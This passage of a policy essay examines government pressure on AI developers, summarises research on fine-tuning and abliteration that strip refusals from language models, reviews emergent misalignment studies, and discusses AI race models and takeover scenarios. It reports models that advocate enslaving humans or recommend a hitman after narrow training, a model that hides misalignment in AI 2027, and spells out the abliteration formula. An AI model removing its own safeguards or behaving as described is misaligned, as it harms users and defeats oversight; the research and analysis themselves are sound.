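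Michael's threat to use export controls against uncooperative developers is cruder, and could reach companies that sell nothing to the Pentagon. Developers need data centres near their foreign customers, and the Commerce Department can block exports of the American chips those data centres use. It could also restrict exports of the models themselves. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, though the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. Courts have little power to review export licensing decisions, so a developer that suspected retaliation would find it much harder to prove than Anthropic did.

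The government has already used export licences to bargain with chipmakers. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for the licences. No comparable deal with an AI developer is public. If Michael's threat has persuaded a developer to loosen its usage policy, the change would look to outsiders like an ordinary commercial decision.

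### Threats without an order

The measures against Anthropic did most of their damage before a court examined them. Agencies cut off Claude within hours of a social media post, and customers began to reconsider their contracts while lawyers were working out what the post meant. Lin's first order came after 27 days. A company with less money might have given in by then, even if its lawyers expected to win.

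Anthropic still kept the two restrictions despite the threat. It had given up most of the others months earlier, in an ordinary negotiation where it presumably feared mainly losing the contract. It could hold out on the last two because most of its customers were civilian. Larkfield might not have that choice if half of its revenue came from military contractors, and if it had signed before the deadline, there would be no lawsuit and no published emails. Cases of successful pressure are therefore likely to be missing from the record, which may make threats look less effective than they are.

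Hegseth never issued the DPA order, so the dispute provides no evidence about how a developer's researchers would behave under one, whether military work would displace safety tests, or how a model would change if officials dictated its training. The six-month phase-out came closest to compulsory service. Hegseth announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services during that time, and Trump threatened prosecution if it did not help. But Amodei had already offered to help with the transition, and the Pentagon was asking only for models Anthropic had already built, so the phase-out did not show what would happen if the company had to do work it had refused.

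## What experiments show about retraining a model to order

Some of the limits the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop were built into Claude itself, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), so removing them would have meant altering the model. No public experiment has retrained a frontier model for a defence ministry, but since 2023 researchers have retrained dozens of models, most of them smaller or older, and measured what else changed.

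### How engineers change a finished model

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Engineers pair requests with the answers they want, and a program adjusts the weights until the model gives those answers a higher probability. If θ stands for the current weights, the program looks for a change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

summed over the examples. The sum covers only the examples, so it puts no direct constraint on how the model answers anything else. If Larkfield fine-tunes its model to discuss bombing targets, the same weights still have to handle questions about tax and medicine, and those answers may change too.

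A cruder method, abliteration, needs no examples of good answers. Engineers run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the numbers that pass between its layers, average them for each set of requests, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, r, in which the model's internal state tends to move when it refuses. They then scale r to length one and replace each relevant weight matrix W with W − rrᵀW, which removes the part of the matrix's output that lies along r.

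### Cheap to remove, harder to remove cleanly

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Ten other examples, none of them explicitly toxic, trained it to put obedience first, and they worked about as well. Even ordinary, harmless instruction data weakened the refusals, though less. A government that had a model's weights could therefore probably remove many of its refusals without the developer's help.

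A government would have more trouble keeping the model's other abilities intact. EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models, had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might refuse as unsafe. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put them to 31 public models. DeepSeek R1 answered 67 per cent, and GPT 5 Nano answered 1.5 per cent. EdgeRunner's own 20-billion-parameter model, which it had already tuned for military work, answered only 3 per cent.

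Abliteration raised the answer rate to 69.5 per cent, and the model's scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. When the engineers pushed the answer rate to 93 per cent, the military scores fell by 14 per cent. Scores on a test of whether the model repeats popular misconceptions fell further, by 13 per cent at the milder setting and 17 per cent at the stronger one. EdgeRunner sells an alternative to stripped-down public models, so it had a commercial reason to report these losses, but they would still matter to an officer using the model because more of its answers would be wrong.

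### From insecure code to violent advice

Early in 2025, researchers found that training a model on a narrow task can do damage well beyond that task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. On new coding tasks, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

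The researchers then asked the retrained GPT-4o eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged the answers and discarded incoherent ones. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. The retrained model said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

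The 20 per cent figure overstates how often the model misbehaved in general, because the team had picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had chosen beforehand. But other teams soon produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent.

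### The same code, for a class

In the most important experiment for a defence ministry, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that users openly asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. A model fine-tuned on this version showed almost no misalignment on the unrelated questions, so the code alone cannot explain the spread of misalignment. They suggest that the intent behind an answer matters. Only a malicious assistant would slip a security hole into the work of someone who trusts it, but a helpful one might write the same hole for a teacher.

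Authorised military work could resemble the teacher's request. If Larkfield truthfully states in its training examples that an officer with legal authority is asking, and why, the model might learn to help officers and otherwise change very little. Examples in which an assistant helps kill people and no reason is given would be closer to the original insecure-code examples.

The team also fine-tuned models to stop refusing harmful requests, which is closer still to what a ministry would order. Those models complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. OpenAI's researchers did find some misalignment in a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which they had trained to comply rather than refuse. It scored 7 per cent on their misalignment test before any narrow fine-tuning, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this to the helpful-only training.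 Fine-tuning it further on harmless data sometimes tripled the score. Removing refusals may therefore cause some broad misalignment, though apparently much less than training on covert sabotage.

The reassuring result from the security class was incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they wrapped the same questions in text that resembled the training requests, mentioning class materials and a legitimate purpose, the misalignment rate rose to 7.1 per cent. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3 per cent. The stated purpose had prevented most of the spread, but one of the two models still showed some misalignment when prompts looked like its training data. In Larkfield's case such prompts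 would come from the armed forces, so the misalignment would be most likely to appear in military use, where the stakes were highest.

### Which models are vulnerable

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models on secure and insecure code and compared the results. Only two became consistently misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, which suggests that frontier models are at greater risk.

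Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size in eight open models, which they fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They measured how much of the available room for misbehaviour each model used up:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that went from misbehaving in 20 per cent of answers to 60 per cent would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. None of the eight models has more than 70 billion parameters, so the study cannot rule out a threshold above 200 billion parameters, but it shows that much smaller models are vulnerable to other kinds of harmful data.

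The two newest models were the least affected, which is encouraging, although the fine-tuning may not have reached much of Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design. The other, Gemma-4-31B, scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception. A ministry that looked only at the average would have missed the deception, which it had most reason to worry about.

### Why the damage spreads

One explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthens the villainous ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports direct evidence for this, a pattern of internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning. When researchers blocked the pattern during training, misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned,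 misalignment rose to as much as 45.4 per cent.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Changing the format of the training data but not its content cut the effect by about half.

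Both explanations may be partly right. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a model can learn only the narrow task, but the broad solution is more stable and efficient, so training tends to find it. Experts the researchers surveyed beforehand did not predict the effect. For Larkfield, the character explanation makes the apparent purpose of the training examples crucial. If Li and colleagues are right, the first place to look for trouble is requests that resemble the military examples, however good the purpose.

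### Limiting the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training early prevented it and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Betley and colleagues, who studied a different model, had doubted that early stopping would work. Trying it takes little effort, but Larkfield could use it only if the ministry accepted a model that still sometimes refused.

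Developers can also mix harmless examples into the training data, or add them afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing them in can hide the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when asked to format its answers like the code in the training data. Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards instead cut the rate in that format to 0.41 per cent. Repairs can also look easier than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to cure a misaligned model with 40 good examples, but most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

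In inoculation prompting, engineers add a training instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a habit, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. This reduces misalignment on ordinary questions, but instructions similar to the one used in training can bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that revive it most strongly put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training.

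Larkfield might try to confine the change by training the military behaviour under an instruction that only the armed forces' systems use. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives this approach some support, because it found that the effects of training spread more widely when the training context was close to the model's default character. The approach would protect civilian users better than soldiers, who would always use the model under that instruction.

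### From laboratory to ministry

*Emergent misalignment and the Anthropic dispute* argues that training frontier models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons risks emergent misalignment. Models have sometimes resisted training that conflicted with their earlier values, which Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* gives as another reason to expect trouble.

The experiments support this worry only in part. Most of the harmful datasets show an assistant deceiving or endangering the person it should be helping, whereas a targeting model would be helping its user. Human writing is also full of soldiers and intelligence officers who are not villains, so a model has respectable characters to imitate. But these reasons for doubt are weaker if the ministry wants something the model has learned to treat as wrong, such as spying on the country's own citizens. Saying in the training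 data that the work is lawful might not be enough, and nobody has published a test of this on a model with as much training in ethics as Claude.

On this evidence, a lawful order to remove refusals probably would not make Larkfield's model recommend hitmen to the public. A smaller fault that appears mainly in military use is more plausible, and ordinary tests would probably miss it.

### Building a separate model

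Larkfield could leave its main model unchanged and build another for the armed forces. Anthropic's Claude Gov shows that customers will accept a special version. *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) describes Claude Gov as cleared for classified military and intelligence tasks. The Pentagon also wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

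FitzGerald and colleagues want developers to go further and repeat the later stages of training without the examples that teach a model to refuse military questions. Engineers would then have fewer refusals to remove and could keep other protections, such as those against harassment or leaking personal information. The proposal is sensible, but the company has not shown that it works. OpenAI's helpful-only model suggests that leaving out refusals can also have side effects, and Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model that had no safety training. A separate model would also need its own safety tests.

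### A test that would settle it

A developer could answer much of the question by training several versions of one frontier model and comparing them:

| Version | Military training examples | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | How often the model already misbehaves |
| Cautious | Military requests with the usual refusals | The effect of any retraining on military material |
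| Authorised | The same requests with full answers and a truthful account of who is asking and why | The effect of a lawful demand |
| Unexplained | The same requests and full answers, with no purpose given | Whether the stated purpose matters |
| Separate | Full answers, in a model that never learned to refuse these requests | Whether building afresh is safer |

The developer should train each version several times, because one run can go wrong by chance. Testers could then measure separate behaviours, as Domingues and colleagues did, and ask every question both in ordinary language and in the format of a military request. They should also give the models long tasks, since a model can answer questions well and still act badly. If the authorised version did no worse than the cautious one in either format, most of the reason to fear emergent misalignment would be gone for that model and that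 demand. If it did worse only in the military format, a stated purpose would have hidden the problem from civilian tests.

Testers with security clearances could publish the rates without releasing the military examples. But they would need many answers, and they could not be sure that the model hadn't recognised the test. Asking eight questions a hundred times each, as many of these studies do, leaves a 45 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears once in a thousand answers. An army that used the model a million times a day would encounter that fault about a thousand times.

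## Models and scenarios of government-directed AI development

Researchers have used mathematical models, written scenarios and crisis exercises to study questions they cannot test by experiment, such as how China would react if the US government merged American AI developers.

### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

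| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. A team gains little by cutting corners when µ is large, because differences in skill usually decide the race, but it can easily win that way when µ is small.

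Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If Larkfield lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to Larkfield, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has now added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Larkfield stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

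s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ is larger than en

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them.

For example, suppose Larkfield, three other American developers and one Chinese developer are racing, with µ at 1 and enmity at 0.3. Each team chooses a safety level of 1/(0.3 × 5), or 0.67, and the race ends in disaster a third of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but they did not consider what would happen if one country merged its teams and this frightened another. Their formula can be extended to that case, though the results below are inferred from the model and are not among their findings.

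| Situation | Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate developers | 5 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| American merger, China unworried | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| American merger, enmity doubles | 2 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% |
| American merger, enmity at its maximum | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the model, the merger makes the race safer unless it raises enmity above 0.75. The true break-even point could be lower or higher. The model gives every team the same enmity towards every other, but Larkfield's managers would presumably mind losing to another American company less than losing to China, so a merger would remove the milder rivalries and leave the strongest one.

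The formula also leaves out the merged project's extra chips and staff, which might give it a longer lead. In the version of the model where every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. If a merger doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity stayed at 0.5, the safety level would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. If enmity also doubled, the safety level would stay at 0.4. China might also merge its own developers and keep the American lead from growing.

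In the model, the race is more dangerous when developers know each other's capabilities. This knowledge raises the risk from 33 to 51 per cent in the example with five developers, because a leader who sees that a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. A government project would receive intelligence reports on foreign competitors that private developers mostly lack. Keeping its own progress secret would lower the risk in the model, but as Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

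Merging teams can raise the risk even if enmity stays the same. This happens when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 0.5 per cent with five teams and 2.1 per cent with two. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The model is useful for showing that a merger has two opposing effects, and that the size of the foreign reaction could decide which is stronger. These percentages are not estimates of any real danger, because nobody knows how to measure µ or e. The model also assumes that making AI safer always slows development, although an AI system that follows instructions reliably is a better product.

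### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). AGI is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher grade of priority order.

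Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the best-known argument for such a project that June. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought developers, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect soldiers to seize laboratories. He put "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he wrote that the companies would merge. If the companies agreed only because they feared something worse, the government would have taken control of them without issuing an order.

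*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. Militaries depend on electricity, steel and computing, but private inventors and companies developed all three, and governments mostly buy them like anyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will be closer to nuclear weapons than to the internet, because a lead of a few months could decide a war. If he is wrong, a government could buy most of what it needs from private companies.

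He wants the state in charge mainly to stop theft, end the race between American companies, and put the technology under democratic authority.

### Protection against theft

Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably cannot protect its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. He says the government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in secure rooms, limit their freedom to leave, and guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories already.

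Theft of model weights could undo a developer's safety work as well as its lead. If Larkfield delayed a release for six months to fix a dangerous model, a country that had copied the weights could run the unfixed version immediately. A developer that could not keep its weights secure would also find it harder to justify the delay.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought doubts that merging Western AGI projects into one would make theft less likely overall. Forethought accepts that one project would probably be harder to steal from than several, all else being equal. But a single project would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it sooner and with more resources. If it grew very large, it would also have more staff to bribe and more buildings to guard. The Manhattan Project had extraordinary security and still leaked to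 the Soviet Union.

The government could also help several companies protect themselves, or require them to meet a high security standard. This is the best answer to Aschenbrenner, because his argument shows that developers need the state's help but not that they need to merge. It depends on whether the government can secure more than one project, and Forethought admits that it has no special expertise on that question.

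### An end to racing at home

Competition might lead every American developer to rush through the most dangerous period, when AI systems do much of the research to improve their successors. Aschenbrenner imagines a laboratory whose alignment measurements look ambiguous just before a big training run. Researchers would like three more months to investigate, but a company that waits may lose to a competitor. A merged project could use some of its lead to wait. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a situation that changed every week, although he is "not confident" that a government project would handle it competently either.

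Merging would remove less of the pressure than one might expect. Teams inside the project could still compete for chips and promotion, and regulators could restrain separate companies without a merger by requiring approval before they train a much more capable model. Forethought also points out that competition can improve safety, because it gives developers reasons to examine rivals' systems and publish research that makes them look responsible. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. If Larkfield merged with its main rival, a researcher who reported a flaw in the joint model would be criticising her own employer's work, perhaps in a classified memo.

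However, competition does not reliably push AI developers to make their models safer. It does so only if customers can tell a safer model from one that merely sounds safer, and some alignment failures may not show up in ordinary use. Competing to look responsible gives developers little reason to spend money on preventing those failures.

A single project might also be harder to pause. If Congress funded it to beat China, a director who wanted a three-month pause would have to explain why she was giving up the lead Congress had paid for. Forethought lists this among several reasons a longer American lead might not produce more caution. Bureaucracy might also slow the project and shorten the lead.

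Nuclear history supports Forethought's broader view that the quality of a project matters more than the number of projects. The US Navy's reactor programme and the Soviet weapons ministry both had near-monopolies and worked in secret, but only the navy gave technical staff the power to delay a schedule.

### Democratic control and concentrated power

Aschenbrenner considers it radical to let private chief executives command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. Democracies already place their armies under elected governments. To prevent abuse, they rely on courts, legislatures, and officers who refuse illegal orders. The boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves have a much shorter record than these safeguards. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would be doing most of their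 jobs.

The same reasoning applies to a president. A coup has usually needed thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems can plan operations, run surveillance and fly aircraft, a leader needs fewer people to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman argue that any AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.

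A single state-backed project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Its leaders could keep the best systems to themselves, since no competitor would force them to sell access. They would probably work closely with the president, which would combine two centres of power. Someone might also train the model to secretly serve one person's interests. Forethought thinks this secret loyalty would be harder to detect if no outside company had the skill and motive to expose it.

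Aschenbrenner points out that the United States does not give private companies nuclear weapons as protection against its own government. But advanced AI might replace the people even a dictator needs to collect taxes, arrest opponents and run ministries, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

Refusals trained into a model become more important under government direction. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a very powerful AI, like a good soldier, should follow constitutional principles even when its operator orders otherwise. Such a model would sometimes refuse an official's orders, which the Pentagon found unacceptable in Claude. A government could reasonably want a weapon that obeys commanders in an emergency, but it would then rely entirely on human institutions to stop an unlawful order, and fewer people in those institutions would be in a position to refuse.

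Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials and that Congress oversee it, unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was hidden from almost all of Congress. Forethought proposes limiting the central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. Competing companies would then adapt and sell the models. These safeguards would help at first, but a project that became more powerful than the institutions overseeing it could ignore them.

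Keeping several companies is not a complete safeguard either, because one of them might pull far ahead or the president might pressure them all into accepting the same terms. Forethought still thinks, with little confidence, that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people in the field estimate. Someone who thought that danger much greater might accept more concentration of power to avoid it, but only if a merger made the AI safer.

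### The left-wing case for public ownership

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies for a different reason. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not hold it while the public's jobs, freedom and lives are at risk. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Ackerman replied three days later that the owners should get "$20 and bus fare". The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, so the government would have to pay them considerably more.

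Like Aschenbrenner, Ackerman believes private owners should not control something so dangerous. But he fears that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and nationalisation could complete that process. A public laboratory run by the Pentagon would answer to many of the same officials he distrusts. Supporters of public ownership could partly avoid this problem by putting the laboratory under a civilian board, requiring it to publish safety results, and giving it no duty to make a profit.

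Removing the profit motive would eliminate one reason for haste, but the history of Hanford shows that others would remain. The officials who released radioactive iodine there in the Green Run had no shareholders, yet they secretly exposed people living nearby.

Free-market critics object that governments always find a reason to control powerful technology. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that calls for political control have accompanied every big advance in communications. Republicans have not consistently shared his view. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Trump's supporters for accusing Democrats of socialism and then welcoming government stakes in private companies. Support for state ownership therefore doesn't strictly follow party lines, though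 supporters in each party would want very different people to run the company.

### Provoking the other side

A national project might also provoke attacks by rival states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that rivals would try to stop any country seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They expect a threatened state to begin with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, it might launch open cyberattacks and eventually strike data centres, which are too large to hide.

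Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each country knows that its rivals can wreck its AI project. Proponents think this could keep the peace, because no country would have much reason to make an all-out attempt at superintelligence. The deterrent works only if countries can see what their rivals are doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than proponents assume. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it cannot show whether the computers inside are running a chatbot or training a superintelligence. A nervous government might therefore bomb a data centre that only runs a chatbot, or fail to notice a superintelligence project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that countries would probably threaten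 sabotage anyway, so it is better to adopt measures that make those threats less likely to cause a war.

Concentrating the whole American effort in one place would also give an enemy a single target. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the American AI industry resilient. It draws on the Cold War, when each superpower protected its nuclear forces so that the other would gain little by striking first. The same logic seems to favour several projects on well-protected sites over a single very large project.

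Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. Advocates say the United States must build it first because whoever owns it would be militarily dominant. If that is true, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. Better security would not solve the problem, because if China could no longer keep pace by stealing the work, it would have more reason to use force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

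### When restraint is worth the risk

Whether countries can avoid an AI race depends partly on how much they value winning it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this model, which it identifies as a central assumption of people who favour racing. Katzke and Futerman instead propose a trust dilemma, in which each country does better by holding back if the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing.

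If the United States thinks there is a probability p that China will hold back, restraint is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. On these numbers, modest confidence in China's restraint would be enough, so inspectors would not need to be very reliable.

The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to winning alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman expect the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. If officials put that value at 9, they would need to believe that China was more likely than not to hold back before doing so themselves. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and they should race whatever China does. Two officials who agreed about Chinese behaviour could still choose opposite policies because one thought an American victory would be safe.

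Even a government that fears the technology may decide to build it. Katzke and Futerman give the example of American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which players race however large the possible catastrophe is. Holding back does not protect a player from a disaster that would strike everyone, because a rival can still cause it.

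Commandeering could affect these calculations even before it changed any AI models. If the president merged Larkfield with its competitors and moved their staff to a guarded site, Chinese officials would probably think it less likely that the United States was holding back. A treaty with inspections might reassure them, and a state that controlled all its developers could promise more on the developers' behalf. But the United States would have to offer the inspections, and the secrecy that protected the project from theft would make them harder to accept.

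### Stories of a takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, Chinese spies steal the weights of a leading American model, and the government increases its control over the fictional developer OpenBrain. The public then learns from a leaked memo that OpenBrain's newest model appears to be misaligned. The White House responds by putting officials on a committee that oversees the company jointly with its executives.

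The story has two endings. In one, the committee lets work continue after superficial fixes, and the AI eventually takes over and kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee restricts the model and brings in outside alignment researchers. The president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain. OpenBrain builds a safer system, and a few people on the committee end up with enormous power.

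In AI 2027, government control takes much the same form in both endings until the oversight committee chooses whether to slow down. The scenario provides no evidence that control makes AI safer or more dangerous, because the committee's vote and the results of slower alignment work are both invented. It does show how a takeover might help, by giving one body enough chips to slow down without losing its lead, and how little it would help if that body preferred to hurry.

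The authors have since changed their forecasts several times. In November 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This forecast about technology makes the story's committee and its use of the Defense Production Act more likely only in that officials would have less time to set up something better.

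In *Soft Nationalization*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect the government to gain influence over AI developers gradually, using whichever legal and financial tools suit the moment. They consider a merged "Project" legally, politically and practically unlikely. Frontier AI involved more than a trillion dollars of private money and tens of thousands of people, unlike the small field of nuclear physics that the army took over in 1942.

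So far, events have followed this prediction more closely than Aschenbrenner's. The American government has used contract terms, a supply chain designation, early access to models and talk of buying shares, while the companies have remained separate and private. But Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and gradual control could be a step towards his project. A gradual takeover helps safety by letting officials correct mistakes, but it may leave nobody clearly responsible for the result. If one agency controlled Larkfield's release dates, another its chips and a third its military contracts, each could assume that another was checking the model.

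| Scenario | What triggers control | Form of control | What happens to alignment | What the authors assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Theft of weights, then a leaked warning | Joint committee over one developer | Superficial fixes | The AI is misaligned and hides it |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | The same committee, plus competitors' computing power | Outside researchers and a safer design | Slower work solves the problem in time |
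| *Soft Nationalization* | Growing concern about national security | A changing mixture of legal and financial controls | Depends on which controls officials choose | Full consolidation is unlikely |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | A Chinese AGI programme, then an American company's request for help | Participants recommend one | Participants weigh it against speed | A Chinese crash programme and a claimed AGI |

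### Crisis exercises

RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US military, asks people to play the president's most senior security advisers in an AI crisis. Girven describes 52 runs of this exercise, each lasting two hours and using one of nine scenarios. The runs totalled more than 1,400 player hours, an average of about thirteen players per run.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Intelligence agencies tell the players that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that its model has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support. The players must decide what to recommend to the president.

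The players first had to judge whether to believe the company. Many then favoured investing money, loosening energy regulations or giving developers access to sensitive government data. Players most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct Chinese work, while those more worried about dangers to humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

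The split suggests that an official's beliefs about AI could matter as much as the available legal powers. In the same crisis, one adviser could recommend taking Larkfield's chips and another could recommend inviting Chinese inspectors. The split also suggests that a government needs its own experts before a crisis begins, because a company asking for help has good reason to exaggerate. The meatpackers who drafted their own order in 2020 showed how much an industry can gain by defining the emergency.

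Other scenarios focus on different dangers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises about a robot insurgency. Players told about a pandemic will probably think more about restricting access to models than players told about a Chinese crash programme.

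### Why exercises are not forecasts

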